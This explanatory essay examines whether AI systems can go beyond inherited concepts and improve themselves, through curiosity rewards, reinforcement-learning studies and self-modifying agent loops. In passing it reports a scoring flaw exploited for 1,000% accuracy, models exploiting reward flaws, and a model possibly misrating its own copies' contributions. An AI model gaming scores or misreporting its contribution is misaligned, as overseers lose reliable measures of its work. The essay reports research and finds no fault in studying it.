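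They do show why such a test would be difficult. Each model learned from about 80 billion word fragments, or perhaps 60 billion words. A model trained on ten trillion words has had more than 160 times as much. If a pre-1911 model failed to find general relativity, it might have had too little text to become good at physics. If it succeeded, we would have to check that no later footnote or misdated book had slipped into the training data, and that the questions hadn't given away too much of the answer, for example by asking whether gravity might bend space.

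The Erdős benchmark avoids most of these difficulties by using problems that had no solution before August 2026. Epoch AI says that none of the models it has tested has a published knowledge cutoff later than June. Developers can therefore train models on everything people had written by then, without deciding what to delete. The benchmark withholds only proofs, but researchers could extend the method to concepts by storing a model today, waiting ten years to see which new concepts mathematicians adopt, and then giving the stored model the problems that led to them. This test would be slow, but its results would be much harder to explain away than those of a test that relied on edited training data.

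### Learning from less data

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen's prediction about training data is easier to state exactly. It specified 300 times less data, but in the dialogue he says that perhaps he should have said 1,000 or 3,000 times less. He had in mind a model trained on ten times as many books as a clever, well-read person has read by the age of 40.

The arithmetic supports the larger number. For a model trained on ten trillion words, his original limit is about 330,000 books of 100,000 words each. The well-read person would need to have read a tenth of those, or three books a day for 30 years. With 3,000 times less data, this falls to about two books a week, which fits a keen reader much better.

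The mathematics of 2026 doesn't help to decide this prediction, because OpenAI hasn't named the model behind the manuscripts and outsiders can't tell how much text it was trained on. A company that can get more text has little reason to train its best model on a three-hundredth of what is available, so the prediction could come true just because nobody tried to train a model that way.

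## What curiosity-driven exploration would add

Training with verifiable rewards reinforces whatever method gets right answers to the problems developers set, so if a familiar method works, nothing pushes the model to try an unfamiliar one. If every attempt fails, the simplest version of this training has nothing to reinforce. A self-improvement loop built this way could use up the ideas similar to those it started with and never explore others, even if the model could have found better ones.

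One possible remedy is an intrinsic reward, a training signal for finding something new or learnable, whether or not it helps with the assigned task. In its simplest form,

total reward = task reward + *β* × intrinsic reward,

where *β* sets how much curiosity counts. If *β* is too large, the system may wander about and neglect the task.

Language models already explore a little, because they choose each word fragment partly at random. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, explains that exploration is hard when only the final answer earns a reward. If a solution needs five unusual steps in a row and the model takes each of them 5% of the time, it will take all five about once in 3.2 million attempts. Rewarding the model for reaching an unfamiliar point after two or three steps could make the rest much easier to find.

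### Formulas for curiosity

Deepak Pathak and colleagues published the best-known curiosity reward in 2017. As *Curiosity Driven Knowledge Retrieval for Mobile Agents* (2026) explains, it treats a large prediction error as a sign that the system hasn't yet captured how that part of its world behaves. One network turns each screen of a game into a short list of numbers, *φ*. Another takes that list and the player's action and predicts the list for the next screen. The reward is

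*r* = (*η*/2) × ‖predicted *φ* − actual *φ*‖²,

where *η* is a scaling constant and the double bars stand for distance. If the prediction is (0.2, 0.5) and the next screen gives (0.6, 0.2), the squared distance is 0.4² + 0.3² = 0.25. The network that produces *φ* learns by guessing, from two successive screens, what the player did in between. It therefore tends to leave out things the player can't affect, such as drifting clouds.

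Random network distillation, which Yuri Burda and colleagues introduced in 2018, doesn't predict the future at all. It starts with a network *f* whose weights are random and never change. A second network, *g*, trains on the screens the system has visited and tries to give the same output as *f*. The reward for a screen *s* is

*r*(*s*) = ‖*g*(*s*) − *f*(*s*)‖².

In a room the system has seen a thousand times, *g* has been trained enough that the reward is close to zero. In a new room, *g* does badly, so the reward is high. The outputs of *f* have no meaning in themselves and serve only as targets that *g* will predict badly in unfamiliar places.

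Jürgen Schmidhuber, who has worked on self-improving AI for more than thirty years, proposed in 1991 to reward learning progress instead:

*r* = prediction error before learning − prediction error after learning.

The system has to measure both errors on the same data, so it needs to keep an old copy of its predictor or a record of how well that copy did.

### The noisy television

These rewards differ most when part of the world is random. Imagine a system that can watch a test card it has already mastered, a television showing random static, or a game whose rules it could learn:

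| What the system watches | Error before | Error after | Reward for error | Reward for progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The test card | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Random static | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| The learnable game | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.3 |

A system rewarded for prediction error will keep watching the static, because static never becomes predictable. If it is rewarded when its predictions improve, it will watch the game instead, and the reward will fall back towards zero once it has learned the rules.

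Pathak's method avoids the problem if the system can't affect the television, but not if the system has a remote control, since every press of a button brings up a new picture. When Burda and colleagues put such a television in a virtual maze, it badly distracted their agent. Random network distillation helps with some kinds of randomness, because *f* always gives the same output for the same screen. But two screens of static are almost never the same, so static can keep looking new.

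AI research produces plenty of random noise. Two small training runs can give different results just because they started with different random weights. A system that treated every such difference as worth investigating could use all its computing power on them.

Learning progress is also a poor guide to subjects that yield nothing for a long time and then suddenly make sense. A system that moved on whenever its error stopped falling would abandon them too early. Learning progress also doesn't measure whether the material matters, since memorising a telephone directory produces steady progress for weeks.

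### Montezuma's Revenge

The Atari game Montezuma's Revenge became the standard test of artificial curiosity. The player earns no points until they climb down ladders, cross a room and jump over a skull to get a key. Random button-pressing almost never gets that far. In 2015, a DeepMind system that matched or beat people at many other Atari games scored zero at this one.

With random network distillation, Burda's team averaged about 8,000 points in 2018, compared with about 4,700 for an average human player. In 2019 Adrien Ecoffet, Jeff Clune and colleagues passed 40,000 with Go-Explore. Go-Explore keeps a list of interesting situations it has reached, returns to one of them, and explores from there. This prevents it from leaving a promising place behind before exploring around it. Returning is easy in a game because a computer can restore any saved position. It is also easy in much of AI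 research, because developers can save a half-trained model and continue from it in several directions.

These results show that curiosity can help an agent find rewards that trial and error alone would miss, but they are weaker evidence that curiosity is useful in general. Adrien Ali Taïga and colleagues tested several curiosity bonuses on a wider set of Atari games and found that they often did no better than simple random exploration. Finding rooms that the designers of Montezuma's Revenge had already built is also different from forming a new concept, which nobody has designed in advance.

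### What many attempts reveal

Researchers who study whether reinforcement learning takes language models anywhere new usually rely on a measure called pass@*k*, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts at a problem succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others,

pass@*k* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a pass@1 of 1% but a pass@256 of about 92%. With a success rate of 0.1%, pass@256 is 23%. A high pass@*k* at large *k* means the model can produce a solution, even if it rarely does.

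Training can raise pass@1 and lower pass@256 at the same time. Suppose a model solves each of 100 problems 10% of the time. Its pass@1 is 10%, and its pass@256 is nearly 100%. If training makes it solve 60 of them 90% of the time and the other 40 never, pass@1 rises to 54% but pass@256 falls to 60%. The trained model is far more useful to someone who wants an answer on the first attempt, but it can no longer solve 40 problems it could solve before.

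*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports this pattern in almost all its tests. It compares models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and questions about pictures. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models (called base models) overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On a set of science and mathematics problems called Minerva, a base model with 32 billion weights solved about 9% more problems within 128 attempts than its trained version did. Six training algorithms gave similar results.

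Lucky guesses could explain some of this. Answers in AIME, an American mathematics competition, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses at a question would include the right answer 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind right answers to the hardest problems the models could solve. The base model had at least one sound argument for 24 of 25 problems in one set, and for five of the six AIME problems they could judge. The pattern was the same in programming, where it is hard to be right by luck because a program must pass every test.

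They concluded that reinforcement learning mostly makes a model more likely to use reasoning it was already capable of. To support this, they measured the probability the base model assigned to the trained model's answers, and found it was about the same as for the answers the base model usually gave. But they made this comparison on only two problems, so it is weaker evidence than the pass@*k* curves.

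Training a model to imitate a stronger model's reasoning, by contrast, raised pass@*k* at every *k* tested, so the student could solve problems it couldn't solve before. *The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) compared imitating worked solutions with reinforcement learning, using one base model and one set of mathematics problems. Imitation kept or increased the number of problems the model could solve on all six tests, while reinforcement learning reduced it on four. These results pose a difficulty for self-improvement, because the best model in the world has no stronger model to imitate.

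Sharpening may still be enough to start a loop. If testing a research idea takes a $10,000 training run, each success costs $1 million on average when 1% of a system's ideas work, and $20,000 when 50% do. That difference would matter to a laboratory even if the weaker system could have produced all the same ideas. So someone who thinks existing concepts are enough can accept everything that Yue and colleagues found. Their findings are a bigger problem for anyone who expects reinforcement learning to supply the new concepts.

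### ProRL

Yue and colleagues thought poor exploration might partly explain their result, and that better methods might change it. Mingjie Liu and colleagues at NVIDIA reported in 2025 that longer training did change it. Their method, ProRL, keeps a small model exploring through a long period of reinforcement learning. Among other things, it stops the model's answers from becoming too uniform and regularly resets the reference model that limits how far the trained model can drift. They found that the trained model could solve some kinds of puzzle that the base model did poorly on, no matter how many attempts it had.

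Wu and colleagues, four of whom also wrote the ProRL paper, later compared ProRL models with their base model question by question, allowing between 1,024 and 16,384 attempts on each. The newer ProRL model solved 48 questions that the base model never solved, only nine of them in mathematics, but it failed on 175 that the base model had solved. Both models solved 2,388 questions, and neither solved the remaining 793.

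Many of ProRL's improvements on puzzles turned out to be sharpening. On one set of hard graph-colouring problems, ProRL was right 96% of the time on the first attempt, compared with 12% for the base model, but both solved every problem within 2,048 attempts. On three other kinds of puzzle, including another graph-colouring set, ProRL stayed ahead at every number of attempts tested. So the original claim seems right only for a few kinds of puzzle, not as a general description of what the training does.

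The count of losses may be too high. Wu and colleagues found that the base model solved 93% of the 2024 AIME problems within 8,192 attempts, while ProRL solved 83%. But with that many attempts, a random guesser would almost certainly hit the right answer to any given AIME question. A base model whose answers vary more also gets more answers right by luck, so some of the problems counted as lost in training may be ones it never really solved. This objection applies less to the graph-colouring results, because large puzzles are harder to solve by luck.

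The question-by-question method is still clearly better than comparing averages. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) also recommends reporting which problems the base model solved but the trained model no longer does.

### Gains hidden by losses

Two studies from 2026 suggest that reinforcement learning teaches models to solve new problems while making them lose the ability to solve others. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, point out that developers usually give the model about eight attempts at each training problem. If it succeeds even once, its estimated success rate is at least 12.5%, which makes its chance of solving the problem at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) almost exactly 100%. Because the model can already solve the problem, further training on it can only make the model's answers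 less varied, which may leave it unable to solve other problems.

In one experiment, a model with 7 billion weights was trained on about 7,500 mathematics problems for 20 passes. Between the fifth pass and the last, its average pass@1 on two harder tests rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while its pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. Yet during training the model solved some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts. The base model could have failed some of these by chance, since a model with a 0.2% success rate on a problem has a 60% chance of failing 256 times in a row.

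A second experiment, by Chen and colleagues, is more convincing. They trained a model only on problems where all eight attempts had failed, and its pass@256 rose above the base model's on two difficult tests. Since the model had no successes to copy, this training could only make the failed attempts less likely. Avoiding failed attempts is a crude kind of exploration, but it seems to have worked better than repeating successful ones.

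The resulting training method concentrates on problems the model hasn't yet solved. On the 30 problems of AIME 2025, the base model solved 16 within 256 attempts, a model with ordinary training solved 14, and one trained by the new method solved 19. Three more problems than the base model is a small gain, and the gains at 256 attempts on the other three tests were much smaller, at most 0.4 percentage points. The new method also lost some accuracy on the first attempt.

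Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) found a similar trade-off in *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*. When they trained a small model only on hard problems, it could solve a steadily growing share of previously unsolvable problems within 128 attempts. But as training continued, it also forgot how to solve easier ones, and the share of all problems it could solve within 128 attempts (pass@128) fell. They think the results of other studies conflict because mathematics tests contain many problems that the base model can already solve, so forgetting outweighs discovery, whereas the model has little to forget on an unfamiliar kind of puzzle.

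Together these studies make it hard to argue that reinforcement learning never gives a model abilities it didn't start with. They also show that a falling pass@*k* doesn't prove that the model learned nothing new. But the gains are small, and a model can solve a new problem without a new concept.

### From zero to every problem

Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, produced the largest jump. They used puzzles based on Manufactoria, an old browser game in which the player builds a factory that sorts robots by the coloured tape they carry. They invented a programming language for the puzzles and wrote new problems, so neither could have appeared in any model's training text. A model with 4 billion weights solved none of the 100 test problems in 128 attempts at each.

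Ordinary reinforcement learning achieved nothing, because no attempt ever succeeded. Sun and colleagues then gave the model partial credit, rewarding it for the share of tests each program passed. That alone also stalled, with fewer than one program in 10,000 passing every test. But when they switched back to rewarding only complete solutions, the success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 training steps and then suddenly rose. By the end, the model solved all the test problems.

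People wrote the tests that gave partial credit, so this isn't an example of curiosity. It does show how much partial credit can help when complete solutions are too rare to learn from. It also shows a risk of using learning progress as a reward, because a system that measured progress by complete solutions would have found almost none for 450 steps and might have stopped trying just before the breakthrough.

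Sun and colleagues also tested how far such learning carries over, using Margaret Boden's distinction between kinds of creativity. On another set of problems, about simulating bouncing balls, trained models did fairly well on harder versions of familiar tasks and on tasks that combined skills they had learned separately. They did poorly when a problem needed a different kind of solution. For example, a ball may start in a position from which it bounces up and down forever, so the quickest solution is to notice the repetition. People who think existing concepts aren't enough would predict roughly this result, although models that failed at such problems in 2025 might solve them with better training.

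Help from a stronger model can have a similar effect to partial credit. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) describes a method that finds problems at the edge of what a model can do, has a teacher guide the model through them, and then uses reinforcement learning to make the new skill reliable. The method raised both pass@1 and pass@256 in three model families. But the new reasoning patterns came from the teacher, so the result doesn't show that a model could find them by exploring.

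### Curiosity rewards for language models

*Curiosity Driven Knowledge Retrieval for Mobile Agents* describes CDE, a method that adds two curiosity rewards to the ordinary training of language models with verifiable rewards. One depends on how improbable the model's own answer was. The other rewards the model when several networks disagree about how well an attempt will turn out, since disagreement suggests that the attempt is unfamiliar.

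In results reported in 2025, CDE scored about three percentage points higher on AIME problems than the same training without curiosity. This is the right control because it separates the effect of curiosity from the effect of further training. But three points is about one problem in a set of 30, and a higher score doesn't show whether the model found new methods or used old ones more reliably.

A reward for improbable text could easily lead a model to write gibberish, the least probable text it can produce, so curiosity needs to be combined with a check on correctness. *How You Begin is How You Reason* (2026) proposes a more selective reward. It trains a set of different openings for the model's reasoning and rewards them for leading to distinct but good solutions. *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (2026) discusses a wider class of rewards that don't need a known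 right answer. It says that these rewards generally can't do better than rewards based on correctness, and that they tend to make models exploit flaws in the reward or give less varied answers.

Any such study also has to show that curiosity does more than add randomness. Yue and colleagues had their trained models choose words more randomly, to make their answers as varied as the base model's. This helped slightly, but the trained models still fell behind the base model as the number of attempts grew. Allowing 32 attempts per training problem instead of eight also helped only a little. So greater variety alone doesn't seem to restore what training removes. Curiosity might still help, but these results don't show that it would.

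### Open-ended search

A curiosity reward changes how a system works on the problems it has. Open-ended search goes further by having the system make up its own problems, so that each solution suggests new and harder ones. In Schlak (2026), *Is It Really Possible That AI Will Soon Go “Foom”?*, an article in Der Spiegel, Jeff Clune, a computer scientist at the University of British Columbia and a leading advocate of open-ended search, compares it to science, in which researchers run an experiment, see whether it supports their idea, and choose the next experiment.

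POET, a system that Clune and colleagues introduced in 2019, shows how this can work. It begins with a simulated two-legged walker on flat ground. It makes small changes to the course, adding a stump, a gap or a slope, and keeps a new course only if it is neither too easy nor too hard for its current walkers. From time to time it tries each walker on other courses. A walker that has learned to cross gaps may be a better starting point for learning to climb stumps than one that has practised only on stumps. In this way POET mastered some courses that walkers couldn't learn when trained on them directly.

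Clune argued the same year that this could be a route to general intelligence. He observed that in machine learning, learned components tend to replace hand-designed ones, and he therefore proposed automating the search for network designs, learning algorithms and training environments. He cited evolution as evidence that such a process can succeed, because it produced human intelligence without aiming for it, with each innovation making others possible. The Darwin Gödel Machine, an AI agent that edits its own code, grew out of the same approach.

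This is a good answer to Benson-Tilsen's worry about systems that mostly make the easy gains, because a system that keeps making new kinds of task wouldn't be limited to the ones its developers thought of. But he could reply that POET's courses are all made of stumps, gaps and slopes, which it can combine endlessly but can't add to with a new kind of obstacle, such as a river. A generator that writes programs, such as a language model, could describe any environment a computer can simulate, but it would still have to find the useful ones.

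Clune told Schlak in July 2026 that he sees about a 10% chance of self-improving AI within two years and a 50% chance within five. He has a financial interest in the outcome, since he co-founded Recursive Superintelligence, which had raised more than $650 million to develop such AI. His forecast is about whether these systems will exist, not whether they would improve quickly and without levelling off.

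In an undated statement, *Why I work on self-improving AI despite the risks*, Clune writes that open-ended algorithms carry particular dangers because they are creative and can surprise us. He also says that the same methods can make AI safer, and that he and his colleagues have used them to find unexpected abilities and failures in leading models. Open-ended search is well suited to finding failures because a model's mistake is often easy to recognise once found.

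### Who judges what is interesting?

Open-ended search needs a way to decide which new problems and results to keep. Zitong Yang, who wrote his doctoral thesis at Stanford on self-improving AI, gave Der Spiegel two reasons to think that people still make these decisions. They choose which piece of code an AI system should improve, and AI systems aren't good enough at judging their own results. If a system can't tell whether its results are good, he says, the search may stop after one round.

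A formula can help select tasks. POET keeps obstacle courses of medium difficulty, and Schmidhuber's reward favours whatever the system is still learning. But a task can meet both criteria and still be pointless, like memorising the telephone directory. Clune and colleagues have tried asking a language model which tasks people would find interesting, since human text contains many opinions about this.

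Researchers have applied the same idea to research itself. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) describes a model trained to propose follow-ups to published papers, and uses three other language models to judge its proposals. One example is a follow-up to *The Invisible Leash*. Before this training, the model suggested getting a language model to write more varied solutions, even wrong ones, ahead of reinforcement learning. The suggestion is sensible, but it combines familiar ideas, since researchers were already working on rewards for diversity.

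A model trained on human text to judge ideas will probably be best at recognising ones similar to those people have already valued. It might have rated non-Euclidean geometry highly in 1900, when mathematicians had come to accept it, but poorly in 1800. If so, even an unrestricted search could keep returning to familiar ideas. The best remedy is a test that doesn't depend on taste, such as whether a new concept makes other problems easier to solve. AI research has such a test, because a better training method eventually produces a better model. But the test is expensive, and an idea may need years of work before it passes.

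### New representations or better search?

The important question for the dispute over human concepts is whether exploration would give a model new internal representations or only help it search with the ones it has. Pass@*k* can't distinguish between these possibilities. A language model gives every text at least a tiny probability, so, as Wu and colleagues point out, the base model could in principle produce any solution. Training only changes which solutions turn up often enough to observe.

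Researchers have therefore begun to look inside models. Nguyen and colleagues compared publicly available models before and after training. For those trained by reinforcement learning, they could predict the final model's behaviour very well by assuming that each small change in the weights had a proportional effect. For those trained to imitate worked solutions, the prediction error was at least 100 times larger. Reinforcement learning also changed the patterns of activity inside the models much less than imitation did. This suggests that reinforcement learning mostly makes new use of features the model already has.

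Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, followed a model with 1 billion weights through 13 stages of reinforcement learning on school arithmetic. They planted mistakes in its working and trained a simple detector, called a probe, to spot them from the model's internal activity. The model's accuracy at the first attempt rose from 58.0% to 61.3%, but the probe did equally well at every stage. Given one case with a mistake and one without, it picked out the mistake about 80% to 84% of the time. A similar probe could tell early stages from late ones from the model's activity at the final answer, but hardly at all from its activity during the reasoning.

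The study is small and tested only one representation, of something the model could already detect. Its earliest stage came after 200 steps of training, so it would have missed any earlier change. Arithmetic is also a poor test for new concepts, since the model could already solve 94.5% of the problems within 256 attempts. Bangera and Gupta show how to look inside a model for a change, but someone would have to repeat their work on a task that requires a concept the model lacks.

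Sun and colleagues' factory puzzles would be a good way to test whether a curiosity reward helps. An experimenter could take a puzzle family that the base model never solves and train several copies of the model on it with the same amount of computing power. One copy would be rewarded only for complete solutions. Another would also get a curiosity reward, and a third would instead get a random bonus of the same average size. None would get partial credit or help from a teacher. If only the copy with the curiosity reward learned to solve the puzzles, that would be good evidence that the reward made the difference.

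The experimenter would then look for the idea that made the solution possible. Suppose the puzzles become easy once you track a certain quantity, as many mechanics problems do once you know about angular momentum. If a probe can already read that quantity from the base model's activity, exploration taught the model to use something it already had. If the probe fails on the base model but works on the curiosity-trained model, and disrupting that part of the activity stops the trained model from solving the puzzles, the trained model has probably formed a new representation. But the base model might have encoded the quantity in a way that a simple probe can't read, so the experimenter should also try more powerful probes.

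Benson-Tilsen would probably also require that the model can use the new quantity on problems of a different kind. Sun and colleagues found that models did worst at something close to this. If a curiosity-driven model could do it without help, that would be the best evidence so far that a system can add to the concepts it inherited from people. If well-designed curiosity rewards kept producing higher scores but no new representations, that would strengthen the case that ideas about intelligence are still missing.

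## How far self-improvement loops have run

Most of the self-improving systems that researchers have built since 2023 improve the program around the language model and leave the model itself unchanged. This program, called a scaffold, controls which prompts the model receives, which tools it can use and what happens to its answers. Since a scaffold is ordinary code, a model that can program can rewrite it, and a round of improvement may take only hours.

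### The Self-Taught Optimizer

Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, gave an early demonstration. They began with a short program called an improver. It takes a piece of code and a way of scoring it, asks a language model for several better versions, and returns the one with the highest score. The improver is itself a piece of code, so they had it improve itself:

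*I*ₜ = *I*ₜ₋₁(*û*, *I*ₜ₋₁, *L*).

Here *L* is the language model, and *û* scores an improver by the average quality of its solutions to some practice tasks. Each round uses the improver produced in the previous round.

Only the improver's code could change. GPT-4's weights stayed fixed, and people chose the tasks and the scoring. On a puzzle about finding a hidden rule in noisy bit strings, performance rose over one to three rounds. One improved version then beat the original improver on five other tasks. Scores rose from 21% to 75% on a kind of logic puzzle, but only from 20.6% to 22.1% on a problem about assigning facilities to locations.

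GPT-4 mostly proposed search methods that computer scientists had known for decades, such as genetic algorithms. Its most common idea was beam search, which keeps several of the best attempts and builds on each. Researchers published a similar technique for language models only after GPT-4's training text ended, so the model had applied an old idea in a new setting without having seen that use in training. This supports the view that recombining existing ideas can start self-improvement.

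The loop needed a capable model. With GPT-3.5, average performance got worse, and only three of 25 runs gained 3% or more. GPT-3.5 often proposed reasonable improvements but wrote bad code for them. A flaw in the scoring formula also gave one program an accuracy of over 1,000% because it returned its answers in an unexpected format.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical design, rewrites its own code only when it can prove that the change will help. Such proofs are practically impossible to find for real AI systems, so *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaces proof with testing. The system starts with one simple coding agent, which reads its test results, proposes a new feature and adds it to its own code. If the new agent can still edit code, it joins an archive from which the system picks the next agent to modify. The system is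 more likely to pick agents with high scores and few descendants, but it can pick any agent in the archive.

The agents could change their tools and their way of working, but not the language model, the archive or the rule for choosing parents. After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, compared with 20% for the first agent. On Polyglot, a test with several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%.

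Again, the improvements were ideas any experienced programmer could have suggested. The agents learned to view a file by line numbers, replace a particular string instead of a whole file, and have a model pick the best of several attempts. But finding a useful sequence of these changes wasn't simple. Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent had scored lower than their own parents. A system that kept only the latest agent did worse.

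Zhang and colleagues also ran a version in which the first agent did all the modifying. This version improved at first, but its gains soon tapered off. Since both versions used the same model and tests, this is good evidence that getting better at self-modification mattered, and that the full loop was recursive for at least part of its run.

The gains carried over better from SWE-bench to Polyglot than the other way around. The agent that evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, nearly matching the agent that evolved there. The Polyglot agent scored 24.5% on SWE-bench, keeping only 15% of the possible gain. *ParetoRSI-Gym* (2026) cites other work that similarly found that loops tuned on one set of tasks helped only partly on unseen tasks.

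### Improving the part that makes improvements

The Darwin Gödel Machine relies on its task, coding, using the same skill as self-modification. An agent that gets better at coding also gets better at reprogramming itself, which wouldn't be true of a task like writing poetry. The system also had a handwritten step, designed for coding, that guided how each agent chose its next improvement. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) removed that restriction. A hyperagent is a single program with one part that does the task and another that modifies the whole program, including the modifying part. The language model, tasks, evaluation and rule for choosing parents stayed fixed in the main experiments.

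Over 100 rounds, hyperagents' accuracy at predicting whether a conference would accept a paper rose from 0% to 71%, compared with 63% for a human-designed reviewer program. The 0% is misleading because the first agent gave its answers in the wrong format. The system also learned to write better reward functions for training a simulated robot. When the part of the system that makes modifications was kept fixed, accuracy on the paper task stayed at 0% and the robot task improved less.

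The best evidence that the system had become better at improving comes from a new task, grading solutions to hard mathematics problems. The original modifying part had 50 rounds to improve a task program that scored 0%, and its median result was still 0%. A modifying part that had evolved on tasks involving papers and robots reached 62% from the same start. Inheriting only the evolved task program gave 10%. Some of the 62 points again came from getting the output format right, but the original modifying part had the same chance to fix the format.

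The evolved modifying parts had started to keep records of their scores and notes on what to try next. One hyperagent noted that an earlier change had gone too far, because the program now accepted 94% of papers and its accuracy had fallen from 61% to 52%. Scientists have long kept such notebooks, so the concept wasn't new, but it helped on a task nobody had designed it for.

The advantage of inherited improvements shrank over a longer run. After 200 rounds of full self-modification on the grading task, hyperagents that had them scored 64% and those that started from scratch scored 61%, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. If learning to improve had compounded strongly, the head start should have grown. Zhang and colleagues say their results don't establish unbounded or self-accelerating improvement.

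Other successors change different parts of the loop. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which judges an agent by the performance of its whole line of descendants, since a mediocre agent may have excellent descendants. Live-SWE-Agent changes its scaffold, especially its tools, while working on a software problem. *Recursa* (November 2026) describes a system meant eventually to improve its model, its scaffold and its way of learning. So far it has improved its store of instructions, skills and memories without help from a stronger model, which raised its performance on held-out tasks. Extending the process to the model and the scaffold is still in progress.

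### AlphaEvolve and the cost of training

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in May 2025, improves code that its developers use to build the next model. It keeps a population of programs and uses Gemini, Google's language model, to alter some of the better ones. An automatic evaluator then scores the results. As *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) explains, the user usually supplies this evaluator, so people decide what to improve and what counts as better.

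Google DeepMind (2025) reports that AlphaEvolve made an important matrix-multiplication kernel in Gemini 23% faster, which cut the model's training time by 1%. It also reduced the time needed to tune such kernels from weeks of expert effort to days of automated experiments. Here an AI system did help build its successor, but the loop was weak. If making the kernel 1.23 times as fast saved 1% of training time, the kernel must have taken up about 5% of it, so even a kernel that took no time would save only 5%. A 1% saving also gives the next round only about 1% more training for the same computing power.

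AlphaEvolve reached its best-known mathematical result largely by searching through familiar techniques. A method based on Volker Strassen's 1969 algorithm needed 49 multiplications to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices. AlphaEvolve found a way to do it with 48 when the entries are complex numbers. This took 15 successful alterations, and the white paper *AlphaEvolve* prints the resulting changes. Many of them are standard machine learning tools, such as adding random noise, penalising large values and varying a setting in cycles. Together, the changes solved a problem that had been open for 56 years. On a collection of more than 50 mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve matched the best known construction in 75% of cases and beat it in 20%.

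A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reported that engineers were regularly using the system to design the company's next AI chips. One of its circuit designs had gone into the silicon, and it had found better rules for managing a computer's cache in two days instead of months. Chip design brings the loop closer to Good's argument, but that loop is slow. The report gives no new figure for Gemini's training time, but it says the payments company Klarna used AlphaEvolve to double the training speed of one of its largest models. Klarna's code may have had more room for improvement than Google's, which would also explain why one large speedup is a poor guide to how long the gains will last.

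### Do newer loops take longer to level off?

In 2025, the LessWrong commenter who had tried to keep graphics programs evolving noticed that newer attempts at recursive self-improvement took longer to reach the point where further rounds bring little or no gain. Some people even published before reaching that point, so nobody knew what would have happened if they had continued. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026), however, reports that most autonomous loops level off rapidly.

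| System | What could change | What stayed fixed | State at the end of the reported run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Taught Optimizer, 2023 | The improver's code | GPT-4, tasks, scoring | Gains over one to three rounds; no plateau established |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, 2025 | The agent's tools and workflow | Model, tests, archive rules | Gains over 80 rounds; plateau not established |
| AlphaEvolve, 2025 | Programs that users selected | Users' goals and evaluators | 1% off Gemini's training time; no later figure |
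| Hyperagents, 2026 | The task program and the part that modifies it | Model, tasks, evaluation, choice of parents | Little advantage from earlier runs after 200 rounds |
| Recursa, 2026 | Instructions, skills and memory | Model and scaffold, so far | Gains on held-out tasks; extension in progress |

The reported runs have become longer, and the claim about early publication fits the Darwin Gödel Machine. Zhang and colleagues leave open whether a longer run would have brought further gains. A run took about two weeks and was expensive, which is an ordinary reason to stop. Their control with a fixed modifier is also direct evidence that a better loop can delay saturation.

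Comparing systems is harder because the amount of work in a round varies. In one round, the Self-Taught Optimizer might test many candidate programs, while the Darwin Gödel Machine produces a single new agent. The systems also use different models and tasks. A fair comparison would run old and new loops with the same model on the same tasks, and plot their scores against the amount of computation used instead of the number of rounds.

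Slow saturation also says little about where a loop will end up. Suppose two loops start at 20% and both approach 60%, according to

score after *t* rounds = 60 − 40 × e^(−*t*/*τ*).

The score reaches 51% after three rounds when *τ* = 2, and after about 60 rounds when *τ* = 40. The second loop would be more likely to be published before it levels off, but both loops have the same limit. To provide evidence of a higher limit, researchers would have to show that later designs end at better scores with the same model and enough computing power, or that the gains stop shrinking.

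### What the AI companies measure

The largest loops are inside AI companies, where people and models improve the next model together. The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) summarizes Anthropic's account of a gradual change. Before 2023, people wrote all the code. Then chatbots began to help, followed by agents that program by themselves and, most recently, agents that delegate to other agents. The final stage would be agents that design and train their successors.

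Anthropic reports that on a task in which models speed up code for training an AI system, the speedup rose from about 3-fold to about 52-fold as its models improved. This measure has an advantage over a percentage score because it doesn't stop at 100%. But the size of the speedup depends on how inefficient the starting code was, and tuning one program is only part of AI research. The result is good evidence that models can make rapid gains with known methods when they can check the outcome immediately.

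Anthropic published a broader measure in a September 2026 post on the pace of AI development. It found that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic's own models made these ratings, and the company notes that a model might misjudge how much another copy of itself contributed. Despite this increase, Anthropic finds no sustained doubling of its pace of progress that it can attribute to AI.

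These findings are compatible. Even if Claude did its 26% of the work instantly, the whole job would go only 1.35 times as fast, by Benson-Tilsen's arithmetic for speeding up part of a job. The calculation is rough because Claude also helps with work it doesn't lead, and because 26% of the work may not take 26% of the time. Schlak describes another source of delay. Anthropic's developers use AI to write more than 80% of the code for their AI systems, but they have to check it line by line because too often it doesn't work.

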